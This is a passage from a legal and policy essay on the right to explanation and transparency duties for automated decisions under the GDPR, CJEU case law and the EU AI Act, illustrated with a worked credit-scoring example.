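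In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded from that omission that people have no right to have a particular decision explained. The European Parliament had wanted to put an explanation in the article itself, but the negotiators left it in a recital. The paper argues that Articles 13 and 14 can require only a general account of how the system works, because they apply when an organisation collects or obtains data, before there is any decision to explain. Article 15 uses the same words, so it should mean the same. On this reading, the applicant could learn that the bank considers income, credit use and missed payments, but not why it refused her.

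Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if it is useful to the person who receives it, in particular for exercising her right to contest a decision. They also argued that explaining a system and explaining its decisions are less separate than the sceptics supposed. For example, anyone who knows the bank's formula and the applicant's three figures can work out her score and see why she failed.

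The drafting history favoured the sceptics, but the provision's purpose favoured Selbst and Powles. Six years later, *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023) still described the matter as one "of some legal controversy". The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), which usually interprets a provision by its context and purpose as well as its wording, has since largely settled it.

### SCHUFA and the question of who decides

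The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the removal of entries she thought wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, calling them trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data-protection authority of the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA, and she went to court.

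SCHUFA argued that only the lender made a decision. On that view, SCHUFA knew the logic but had no duty to explain it, while the lender might have had the duty but generally lacked the information to fulfil it. A person could therefore ask both companies without getting an explanation.

Article 22 applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, which was automated. The effects were significant because, as the German court had found, a bank that received an insufficient score refused the loan in almost all cases. A score is therefore itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

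The ruling also established that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless it fell under an exception. The law firm Michalsons notes that the CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised the scoring.

For the loan applicant, the ruling means that a bank and its scoring supplier cannot each refer her to the other. But this protection depends on how strongly the bank relies on the score. If a loan officer really considers each file and often overrules the system, the score may no longer count as a decision, and she may lose her right under Article 15. Article 86 of the AI Act, which has its own conditions, also covers some decisions that people make with the help of AI.

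### Dun & Bradstreet and what an explanation must contain

SCHUFA determined who has to explain. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what they have to explain. The case concerned the woman who was refused a phone contract costing €10 a month. The credit agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her also indicated that her credit standing was very good, although the phone company had turned her down for poor credit.

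An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The agency gave her nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. The woman sued again. The next court appointed an expert, who proposed that she should receive:

- the personal data that went into the score;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value that the agency had assigned to her for each factor;
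- the intervals within which different data earned the same value;
- a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the account.

The Austrian court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required. The CJEU began with the word "meaningful" in Article 15, which varies between the official translations. The French and Dutch versions suggest useful information, the Romanian relevant and the Spanish significant, while the German and English can also mean intelligible. The judges decided that these meanings complement one another. Turning to the article's purpose, they reasoned that a person cannot properly contest a decision whose reasons she does not understand, so Article 15 gives her "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. This is close to what Selbst and Powles had argued. The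 right still covers only solely automated decisions, a limit the sceptics had also stressed.

The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. It described the necessary explanation as follows.

| Possible content | The CJEU's position |
|---|---|
| Which of her personal data the agency used | She must be able to understand this |
| The procedure and principles applied | Required, and they must be those "actually applied" |
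| A complex formula | Not enough, because it is not concise and intelligible |
| A detailed description of every step | Not enough, for the same reason |
| How far different data would have changed the result | A court may find this sufficient for profiling |

The complexity of a system is no excuse for not explaining it. The last row is in effect a counterfactual explanation. Wachter and Mittelstadt, two of the sceptics of 2017, had proposed this method with Chris Russell as a way to explain decisions without revealing how the model works. The bank could tell its applicant that it used her income, credit use and payment record, that high credit use counted most against her, and that she would have passed if her credit use had been 26%. The bank's formula is so short that she would probably understand it too, and the judgment does not stop a bank from offering it.

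Trade secrets were the agency's main defence. Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this, because a country may not fix the balance between secrecy and access in advance. The authority or court that receives the disputed information must weigh the two in each case, and may order full or partial disclosure. The GDPR lets authorities obtain all the information they need and binds their staff to professional secrecy, so a company risks less by showing them its formula than by publishing it.

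The same procedure applies when checking an explanation would require other people's data, such as the expert's list of scores. The applicant may therefore receive an explanation that she cannot fully verify, though a judge can. She can still check her own data, which Article 15 lets her access separately. The Austrian court had worried that without verification a company could give false information, and its own case suggested that the worry was justified. The CJEU demands a faithful explanation by requiring the principles "actually applied", but it leaves much of the work of detecting unfaithful ones to authorities and courts.

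According to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to "understand and challenge" the decision. BEUC wants to apply the same standard to the AI Act. It also cites *Ligue des droits humains*, a 2023 ruling on police data, in which the CJEU said that people need enough information to decide whether there is any point in going to court. On this view, a true explanation that persuades someone not to sue also serves its purpose.

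### The pending changes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws that is separate from the 2026 Omnibus amending the AI Act. The proposal would clarify that a company may automate a decision that a contract requires even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objects that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal does not change the meaning of "meaningful information about the logic involved", so it would affect when companies may automate decisions more than what they must explain.

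EU governments were sceptical. Their early compromise draft dropped the change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). They agreed their common position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that this position keeps the existing definition of personal data and deals mainly with AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents. Negotiations can start only when the European Parliament also has a position, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Until the institutions agree on a text, the present Article 22 and both judgments stand.

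A proposed change to Article 12 could matter more to people seeking reasons. Article 12 governs how organisations handle requests under Article 15, and the Commission wants to make it easier to refuse requests it regards as abusive, including those made for purposes other than protecting personal data. The campaign group Liberties says this will make it harder for people to get the data companies hold on them. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers. It also describes a European Trade Union Institute study, according to which the proposal weakens the data rights of all workers in the EU. A driver who wants to know why an app cut his pay is interested in his pay, not in data protection for its own sake. If that made his request abusive, he could keep his right to an explanation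 in theory but lose the usual way of exercising it.

### True reasons for bad rules

An accurate explanation of a decision may not show whether the decision was justified. The applicant may learn that her credit use lowered her score by 45 points without learning why each percentage point should lower it by 1.5. Selbst and Solon Barocas make this objection in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), where they distinguish rules that people cannot inspect from rules that people can read but that make no sense to them. Explaining a model helps with the first problem but not the second, because a system that learns from data may rely on a real statistical pattern for which nobody has a reason. If the bank's formula deducted 30 points from people who apply at night, a faithful explanation would include this rule, but the applicant still would not know whether it was fair.

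The explanation would still have helped her, because nobody could have challenged the rule about night-time applications without knowing it existed. But judging such a rule also requires knowing how the developers chose their data, what they meant the system to predict, and what they tested. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document these choices.

Vredenburgh accepts much of the objection and defines the right accordingly. She argues that decision-makers should state the rule and the main reasons for it, which she calls a normative explanation. The bank would have to say, for example, that borrowers who use most of their credit limit have defaulted more often. The applicant, or an adviser, could then ask whether this held for people with her income and whether the bank had checked. This answers the objection better than asking for more detail about the model, though many applicants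 would need an adviser.

EU law goes only part of the way towards it. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the CJEU required companies to explain the procedure and principles behind a result, but did not say that they must justify them to the person. The duty to have a sound rule comes from other law. In the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU said that national laws authorising automated decisions must require appropriate statistical procedures and measures against discriminatory effects. The German law at issue already allowed lenders to use a score only if the data behind it were demonstrably relevant under a scientifically recognised method. So a company may have to prove to an authority that its rule is justified without having to convince the person it refused.

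Other philosophers doubt that there should be a general right to an explanation. Taylor argues that what people want from explanations is difficult, perhaps impossible, to get from automated systems, and would rather judge the systems by their outcomes. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg, in *No right to an explanation* (2025), argue that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted, according to a summary by the research group MINT. Seth Lazar, by contrast, holds that people must be able to know about and challenge the exercise of governing power, and that opaque systems may make this impossible, as MINT reports.

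Vredenburgh accepts that outcomes can reveal discrimination that no single explanation would show. She points to American employment law, which relies on statistical patterns to detect discrimination, and suggests that free advisers could collect complaints from many people and look for such patterns.

She also concedes that explanations are sometimes too burdensome to provide, and that they are of little use without an appeals process. When a decision harms people or withholds something they are entitled to, she would forbid systems so opaque that people cannot understand how to comply with the rules. For benefits, where any single refusal matters less, she would accept more abstract explanations. On this view, a personal explanation for every automated decision would be excessive, and the case for a personal explanation is strongest when the decision is serious and the person can do something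 about it.

Judging a bank's system only by its outcomes would not protect an applicant whom the bank had wrongly recorded as missing a payment. Suppose the bank's records are right for 99 applicants in 100 and its system treats every group equally. An auditor would probably approve the system, but one applicant in 100 would still have a wrong entry on file, and often only she would know that she had paid.

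## The case for records and access for authorities

Even if every file is correct and every refusal letter truthful, a lender may treat one group of applicants worse than another without any applicant being able to tell. Some scholars therefore think that giving individuals labels or reasons does little for oversight. They would rather require companies to keep records and give authorities the power to inspect them.

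### A gap that no letter shows

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two ethnic groups apply to a lender, which approves 600 in group A and 450 in group B. The approval rates are 60% and 45%, so group B's rate is 0.75 times group A's. American guidelines on hiring generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group.

Each of the lender's 950 refusal letters discloses the use of AI and gives the true reasons, such as high credit use or a missed payment. A refused applicant can check every line of her letter and find nothing wrong, because the ratio of approval rates depends on how many people in each group applied and how many succeeded. Comparing letters with friends would not help much. If 20 applicants from each group met and found that 12 from group A and 9 from group B had succeeded, the ratio would again be 0.75, but chance alone would produce a gap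 at least that wide roughly four times in ten. For all 2,000 applications, the difference of 0.15 has a standard error of √(0.525 × 0.475 × 2/1,000) ≈ 0.022, where 0.525 is the overall approval rate. Chance would practically never produce a gap of nearly seven standard errors.

Even so, the ratio does not prove that the lender discriminates. Either of these two lenders would have the same totals:

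| | Sound finances | Weak finances | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender 1, group A | 525 of 700 approved (75%) | 75 of 300 (25%) | 600 of 1,000 |
| Lender 1, group B | 300 of 400 (75%) | 150 of 600 (25%) | 450 of 1,000 |
| Lender 2, group A | 480 of 600 (80%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 600 of 1,000 |
| Lender 2, group B | 360 of 600 (60%) | 90 of 400 (22.5%) | 450 of 1,000 |

Lender 1 treats people with similar finances alike, and its approval gap arises because fewer applicants in group B have sound finances. An investigator might still ask whether its test of sound finances predicts repayment. Lender 2 approves group B less often at the same level of finances, so something else must be lowering their scores. Perhaps its formula deducts points for postcodes where many of them live. Lender 2 could truthfully tell an applicant that her postcode lowered her score by 30 points, but she still wouldn't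 know how many residents of that postcode belong to her group, or whether its residents repay less often than other people.

Only someone with all 2,000 files can tell the two lenders apart. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) argue more generally in *Accountable Algorithms* that non-discrimination is a property of a rule and can be examined only across individuals. They add that checks by individuals miss departures from the rule in their own favour, since someone who wrongly received a loan has no reason to complain.

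The files must also include group membership, which lenders often do not record. In a 2014 white paper cited by *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau described a way to estimate race and ethnicity from public information. In the EU, the 2026 Omnibus lets companies process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards such as deletion and limits on reuse. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with Amnesty International and other groups, objects that this may make the use of such data normal rather than exceptional. The worry is reasonable, but an authority cannot calculate the ratio without some information about group membership.

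### Why individuals can do little with what companies tell them

Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to an explanation looks like a remedy but improves nothing. They compare it with consent to privacy policies. People accept policies they do not read and cannot negotiate, so their consent now protects the company more than it protects them. Edwards and Veale fear the same will happen with explanations. Even an ordinary request for one's own data takes so much time and persistence that mainly journalists and insiders use it effectively. Few people have legal aid or can join a collective action. An explanation may also come too late. American systems for predicting reoffending had treated Black people unfairly for years before the bias was discovered.

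The CJEU has since settled many of the legal doubts that Edwards and Veale had about the GDPR. Their practical objections remain, because neither judgment gives an applicant more time or a comparison with thousands of other applicants.

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, reject the assumption that being able to see a system means being able to govern it. They list ten limits of transparency. One is that disclosure achieves little when its recipients have no power over the company, and may only make them cynical if nothing changes. A company can also disclose so much that nobody finds the important part. Even a full account can go out of date, since a bank could explain its system in March and retrain it in April. *Transparent to whom* concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a "critical audience", which a single refused applicant can hardly be.

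Labels have the same weakness. During a British general election campaign, parties sent voters targeted adverts that outsiders could not see. Volunteers installed a tool called WhoTargetsMe to track them, but according to Edwards and Veale their count was partial and unrepresentative. If the adverts had carried an "AI generated" caption, each voter would have learned something about the advert in front of her, but nobody would have learned how many such adverts a party had sent, or to whom.

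Zalnieriute (2021), in *“Transparency-Washing” in the Digital Age*, traces the prominence of transparency in these debates to the agenda of technology companies. She argues that initiatives by IBM, Google and Facebook divert attention from the companies' power and practices. Companies may well favour transparency because it requires little of them, but that alone does not show it is useless to the people who receive it.

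### What inspectors would need

The alternative is a set of records and powers that each let an inspector check something the recipient of a label or an explanation cannot.

| Record or power | What an inspector could learn about a label or notice | What an inspector could learn about an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Public register of systems | Which companies ought to be giving notices | Whom to ask for the files |
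| Technical documentation | Which marks the provider embeds, and how often detectors miss them | Which factors the developers chose, and why |
| Logs of each use | Whether an unlabelled picture or decision came from the system | Whether the stated reasons add up to the recorded score |
| Audit of many cases | What share of AI content carries a mark | Whether refusals fall more heavily on one group |
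| Access to data, source code and model | Whether the marking software runs on every output | Whether the system uses a factor that no letter mentions |

Suppose the bank gives the applicant in the earlier example a factor-by-factor explanation of a score of 450, and an inspector then checks its log. If the recorded score is 450, the explanation is complete. If it is 420, the bank has left out a factor that lowered the score by 30 points. The inspector can rerun the stored version of the system, changing one input at a time, to find the missing factor, such as applying at night or living in a certain postcode. The applicant could not do this herself unless the bank gave her its formula and her score, or let her run the system.

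Checking compliance with labelling rules requires different records. To check whether a human reviewed an unlabelled AI-written article, an inspector would need to know who opened it, when, and what they changed. The EU's Code of Practice does not oblige publishers to record this.

Logs can also be misleading. Kroll and colleagues warn that a log does not guarantee an accurate picture of what the system did unless the inspector can also see the source code, the input data and the other software on the machine. Buscemi and colleagues include one safeguard, the tamper-evident log, among their checks for the AI Act. In a common design, each entry contains a hash of the entry before it, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain. This makes later changes detectable, but it does not show whether an entry was false when the company wrote it.

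Kroll and colleagues want designers to build proof into a system from the start, and they describe two techniques. With a cryptographic commitment, a bank publishes a hash of its scoring rule combined with a secret random number before making any decisions. The random number stops outsiders from guessing the rule and testing their guess against the hash. If someone later complains, the bank shows the rule and the number to an authority, which recomputes the hash. A match proves that the bank has not replaced the rule. With a zero-knowledge proof, the bank can show that the committed rule produced a particular score without revealing the rule to anybody. They use such tools to redesign the American diversity visa lottery so that applicants could verify that officials had followed the announced procedure.

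Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes rather than in the code. Lender 2, for example, could prove that it had applied its postcode rule identically to everybody, and the ratio would still be 0.75. Kroll and colleagues accept that consistent application does not make a rule good, and they discuss separate methods for detecting discrimination. An authority therefore needs to examine outcomes as well as procedure.

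Source code alone does not settle much either. If a system has learned from data, its code shows how it learned but not the rule it learned. An inspector also needs the trained model and, ideally, a chance to test it on invented applicants. The AI Act gives market surveillance authorities a route to source code. According to the comparison of laws in *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026), authorities under the Act's high-risk rules, the GDPR and Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act can obtain the model and its training data on request or in some cases. Górski notes that code, weights and training data would not give the affected person knowledge she could act on. This is a good reason to send such material to a specialist, but it does not justify withholding reasons from the affected person.

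In practice, authorities can have much narrower access. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) reports that enforcement of AI rules often falters for lack of evidence, because regulators and auditors have too little access to models. It offers a method that derives explanations from a system's past outputs alone, which would help an authority faced with a claim of trade secrecy. But past outputs reveal less about kinds of applicant the lender has never scored. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the view that an investigator may have to go further and watch a program run with real users and data to understand its effects.

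An authority can use any of these powers only if it knows that the system exists. Under the AI Act, the provider of a system in a listed area can sometimes decide for itself that the system is not high-risk. The Commission proposed to end public registration of such systems. EDRi pointed out that authorities could still have requested a provider's files but might not have known which providers to ask. The final Omnibus keeps the registration, though the public entry no longer has to include the provider's reasons or the countries where it sells the system. China also requires companies to file certain algorithms with the government.

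### Whether authorities would look

In 2018, Edwards and Veale described Europe's data-protection authorities as badly underfunded and staffed mostly by lawyers and civil servants with little technical training. The problem persists. Buscemi and colleagues find that EU countries differ in how ready they are to check compliance with the AI Act. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that audits take considerable expertise and that it is unclear who should do them. The Omnibus has also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring until December 2027, so inspectors cannot yet count on the records the Act will require.

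Courts have been cautious too. In 2018 Edwards and Veale could find no reported British case in which a court had ordered a party to disclose the source code of a decision-support system. In a 1993 Scottish dispute over compensation for compulsorily acquired land, software had calculated the economic rent. The tribunal was troubled that nobody had shown how it did so, but it disregarded the figure rather than ask for more information. That response at least gives parties that rely on software a reason to explain it in future cases. Edwards and Veale suggest that courts and watchdogs could examine models in secure facilities, like those where national statistics offices let researchers analyse confidential data.

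Zalnieriute has since extended her criticism to records themselves. In *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State*, she includes audits, impact assessments and documentation among the procedures that distract people from the power of AI companies. She grants that procedures have value, but argues that people tend to judge an outcome by whether the process seemed fair, so a company can use a respectable process to make a harmful policy acceptable. She would prefer binding obligations, prohibitions, and the taxation and break-up of AI companies. She is right that somebody has to decide which practices to allow, because records cannot settle whether lenders should be able to score people by postcode. But if lawmakers banned postcode scoring, the authority would need lenders' records to find out who was still doing it.

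Records held for authorities also leave the injured person waiting. If an audit forces lender 2 to drop its postcode rule after two years, the people it had refused still went without their loans. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) would therefore give individuals some of an inspector's powers. They could verify that the company had processed their data correctly, see how the system treated comparable people, and test whether correcting a disputed entry changes the result. At present, someone who suspects discrimination usually has to sue to obtain such evidence. The proposal treats these rights as an addition to audits, which seems right. An applicant with a wrongly recorded missed payment could check whether the system would approve her with the correct entry. Seeing comparable cases would help less, because they contain other people's data and a few of them would not reveal a gap between groups.

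Individuals have also corrected authorities. The women in the SCHUFA and *Dun & Bradstreet* cases went to court after public authorities had sided with the credit agencies. If the law had relied on those authorities alone, both cases would have ended there.

People complain only about harms they notice, however, and none of the 550 refused applicants in group B can see the gap. Article 80 of the GDPR partly addresses this. It gives people the right to have an organisation complain and sue on their behalf, and it lets each EU country decide whether organisations may also act without being asked. Edwards and Veale think consumer and civil-rights groups could use that power to monitor whole sectors. To establish a breach, these groups would need much the same access as an inspector, including to training data, inputs, outputs and models.

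## How the EU AI Act divides the two duties

The AI Act requires disclosure, explanation and record keeping in separate articles with different starting dates. The disclosure duties in Article 50, which cover chatbots and AI-generated content, have applied since 2 August 2026, so people already have a right to know that they are chatting with AI. The duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring start on 2 December 2027. One of these is also a disclosure duty, which will require a bank to tell applicants that such a system took part in its decision. Until then, people have no right under the Act to know that AI helped make a decision about them.

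| Article | Who owes it | To whom | What | From | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider | People who interact with the system | Notice that it is AI | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| 50(2) | Provider | Anyone exposed to the content | Machine-readable mark and a means of detecting it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before August | €15 million or 3% |
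| 50(3) | Deployer | People exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Notice that the system is operating | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| 50(4) | Deployer | Viewers, listeners and readers | Visible label on deepfakes and some texts of public interest | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| 26(7) | Employer | Workers and their representatives | Notice before it uses a high-risk system at work | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
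| 26(11) | Deployer | People about whom the system makes or helps to make decisions | Notice that it uses a high-risk system on them | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | Instructions, including the system's limits | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| 11, 12 and 26(6) | Provider, and for logs also the deployer | Authorities that ask | Technical documentation and logs | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
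| 86 | Deployer | The person affected | Explanation of the decision | Unclear, probably 2 December 2027 in effect | Each EU country decides |

The dates for high-risk systems are those for the Annex III list, which includes credit scoring. The percentage is of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures, or the lower one for small and medium-sized companies. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could have to pay up to €60 million for an unlabelled deepfake, and a chatbot maker with a turnover of €4 million could have to pay up to €120,000 for a missing notice.

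### Notices from systems that talk to people

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret Article 50 and give dozens of examples. They are not binding, because only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. In July 2026 the Commission approved only their content. According to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. The Commission's web page, last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages.

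Article 50(1) requires a provider to give notice only if its product is an AI system intended to interact directly with people. An out-of-office email does not meet the definition of AI, and a spam filter involves no real exchange. The rule also excludes AI agents that trade messages no human reads. The Commission further excludes decision-support systems that run in the background and only show their user a result. The bank's scoring system fits that description, so the loan applicant gets no notice of it under Article 50, however much it influenced the bank's decision to refuse her.

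The duty covers only direct interaction, which leaves another gap. If a customer service employee uses an AI tool to draft a reply, reviews it properly and sends it, the customer is dealing with a human, and nobody has to notify her. The Commission tries to prevent abuse by adding that the mere possibility of human review does not remove the duty. But only the company knows whether anyone reviewed a message, so the customer cannot tell whether she should have received a notice.

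The notice is unnecessary where the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The Commission takes this test from consumer law and applies it in two steps. The provider identifies who is likely to use the system, including people outside its target market, and then considers what an average member of that audience would notice. If children or elderly people are likely users, the provider must expect them to notice less. People who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one, so the exception covers only cases that leave almost no doubt. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot does not, and neither does a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal. A bank that serves the general public could hardly rely on the exception.

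Providers may choose the form of the notice, but a sentence in the terms and conditions, an invisible watermark, the word "assistant", or a banner announcing that "Services on this website use AI" is not enough. One prominent notice before the conversation is usually sufficient. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice, complaints handling and AI companions, but warns that people stop noticing messages they see too often. A system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever somebody asks, so the answer Siri once gave Walsh would not comply.

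Walsh's example of a bot that negotiates for a car has become a practical matter too. An AI agent that makes bookings or concludes contracts must disclose that it is AI and, on the Commission's reading, on whose behalf it is acting. Its provider often cannot know in advance whom the agent will contact, and should then design it to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a human. Disclosing who is behind the agent goes beyond the wording of Article 50(1), which only mentions informing people that they are interacting with an AI system. The addition is sensible because someone who makes a deal with software needs to know who will honour it, but a provider could dispute that the Act requires it.

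Police forces may use undercover AI agents without a notice if the law authorises this and contains safeguards. The exception does not cover systems the public uses to report crimes, such as a chatbot on a police website.

### Marks and labels on content

Article 50(2) requires providers of generative systems both to mark their output in a machine-readable way and to give others a means of detecting the mark. The Act requires the technical solution to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. In the Commission's reading, a reliable solution identifies the provider's content correctly in normal conditions, and a robust one still does so after someone has altered the file or attacked the mark. An interoperable one works with other companies' systems.

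These requirements apply only as far as technically feasible, and providers may consider cost and the state of the art. They need not use experimental methods. A company that has not signed the Code of Practice should compare its own measures with the Code's and may receive more requests for information. Some narrow cases are exempt, such as engineering designs that stay within a company. A car's navigation system may rely on metadata alone, as long as its output cannot leave the vehicle.

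Article 50(3) requires deployers to tell people when they are exposed to a system that infers emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, or that uses such data to sort people into categories. Kowalski's *AI Act* (2026), an overview from the law firm DAC Beachcroft, mentions the Commission's example of an exhibition room where cameras assign visitors to age groups, with a notice at every entrance. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the deployer does not have to state the system's purpose. Visitors therefore learn that the cameras are classifying them but not why, unless data-protection law entitles them to more. A notice also doesn't make a prohibited system lawful, and the Act generally prohibits emotion recognition at work and in schools.

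Under Article 50(4), the deployer must visibly label deepfakes. The definition refers to content that resembles "existing" persons, objects, places, entities or events, which the European Commission takes to include anything that could plausibly exist. A realistic video of an invented bank adviser can therefore be a deepfake, but an image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower cannot. This reading suits the purpose of the rule, because an invented customer who praises a loan may mislead viewers as effectively as a cloned celebrity. But it stretches the word "existing", and a company fined over an invented face could fairly argue in court that no label was required.

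Whether content counts as a deepfake depends on whether it would falsely appear authentic or truthful to the audience the deployer can foresee, not on the deployer's intentions. If that audience includes children, it may be enough that the content would mislead them. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, the deployer still has to disclose the deepfake, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. When content is both informative and creative, the Commission applies the normal disclosure rule.

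Many people who make or spread deepfakes do not have to label them. Someone who makes a deepfake in a purely personal capacity and posts it on social media is not a deployer, although someone who regularly earns money from such posts is. A company that commissions an advert without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer either. A platform that merely hosts the video has no labelling duty under the AI Act, though other EU law expects very large platforms to deal with deceptive content. In all these cases, the provider must still include a hidden mark that can be detected only with software. The Commission gives the example of a deepfake on a family Christmas card, which needs a machine-readable mark but no label.

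Article 50(4) also covers AI-generated or manipulated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, so a fantasy novel does not need a label. "Published" means accessible to a large, indeterminate number of readers, so a refusal letter or a consultant's advice to a client is exempt. An AI-written storm warning on a weather service's social media profile needs a label, as does an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision.

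Neither text needs the label if a human has reviewed it, or an editor has exercised control over it, and a person or company holds editorial responsibility. Under the Commission's minimum conditions, the reviewer must know the subject and check the substance, including the facts. Correcting the grammar is not enough, nor is having a second AI system edit the first one's work. The exemption lapses if AI substantively changes the text after the editor has approved it. The responsible person or organisation should publish its name and contact details where readers can easily find them.

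These conditions partly address the earlier objection that a reader cannot tell whether anyone reviewed an unlabelled article. The reader should at least be able to find out whom to ask, but still has to trust the answer.

### What the high-risk rules add

Article 26(11) will require the bank to disclose the scoring system. Deployers of Annex III systems that make decisions about people, or help humans make them, must tell those people that they are subject to the system. The European Commission treats this notice as distinct from the one in Article 50 but lets companies combine them, so the bank could disclose its chatbot and its scoring system in the same message. Recital 93 adds that the notice should state the system's purpose and the type of decisions it makes, and mention the right to an explanation. Recitals create no duties, so the bank might omit these points and still comply with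 the article.

Article 26(7) will require employers to inform workers and their representatives before putting a high-risk system into use at work. This notice comes earlier than the one for loan applicants and goes to people who can negotiate collectively. Article 2(11) allows EU countries to keep or introduce rules that favour workers more, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act. Workers in some countries may therefore already have such rights.

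The bank cannot explain a system it doesn't understand, so Article 13 requires the provider to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, known risks and intended purpose. Where applicable, they must also cover any features that supply information relevant to explaining an output. A provider whose system has no such feature may therefore have nothing to describe, and the bank must then find its own way to explain individual refusals.

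Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must draw up technical documentation and keep it for ten years. The system must be able to record events automatically, so that risks can be spotted and its operation monitored. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Banks keep them with the records that financial law already requires. For remote biometric identification, Article 12 requires the logs to include the input data that led to a match, but it lists no specific entries for credit scoring. A provider could therefore design logs that satisfy Article 12 but are not enough to reconstruct why an applicant was refused credit.

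Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, can request this documentation. They can obtain a high-risk system's source code only if they need it to assess compliance and if tests and documents have proved insufficient. The 2026 Omnibus did not postpone these powers, but until December 2027 authorities have no requirements against which to assess credit scoring.

All this depends on which systems count as high-risk. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the question and expects to complete them by the end of 2026. Kowalski reports that, under the draft, putting a human in the process would not take a system off the high-risk list, and several AI systems that jointly influence one decision would count as a single system. Both points would make the rules harder to avoid. However, Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that a listed system is not high-risk,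 for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so a provider of credit scoring is unlikely to be able to rely on it.

### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when four conditions hold, according to the text published by the European Commission:

1. the system is a high-risk system on the Annex III list, other than one used in critical infrastructure;
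2. the deployer took its decision on the basis of the system's output;
3. the decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way;
4. she considers that it has an adverse impact on her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The fourth condition is generous because it depends on what the affected person considers, not on what she can prove, though a court might still expect her to have some grounds. Article 86 differs most from the GDPR in the second condition, since the GDPR's right to an explanation covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Suppose an employer's software ranks 200 job applicants, and a recruiter reads the top 40 files with care and rejects half of them. Those 20 people may have no right to an explanation under the GDPR, because a human really made the decision, but they would have one under Article 86, because the recruiter used the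 ranking.

Article 86(3) limits the right to an explanation to cases where EU law does not already provide it. A person entitled to an explanation under the GDPR therefore has to rely on the GDPR, and a loan applicant probably has to rely on the consumer credit directive. This means Article 86 matters most for decisions involving both humans and AI in fields such as hiring, education and public benefits, where no other EU law requires reasons. Article 86(2) also allows EU or national law to make exceptions.

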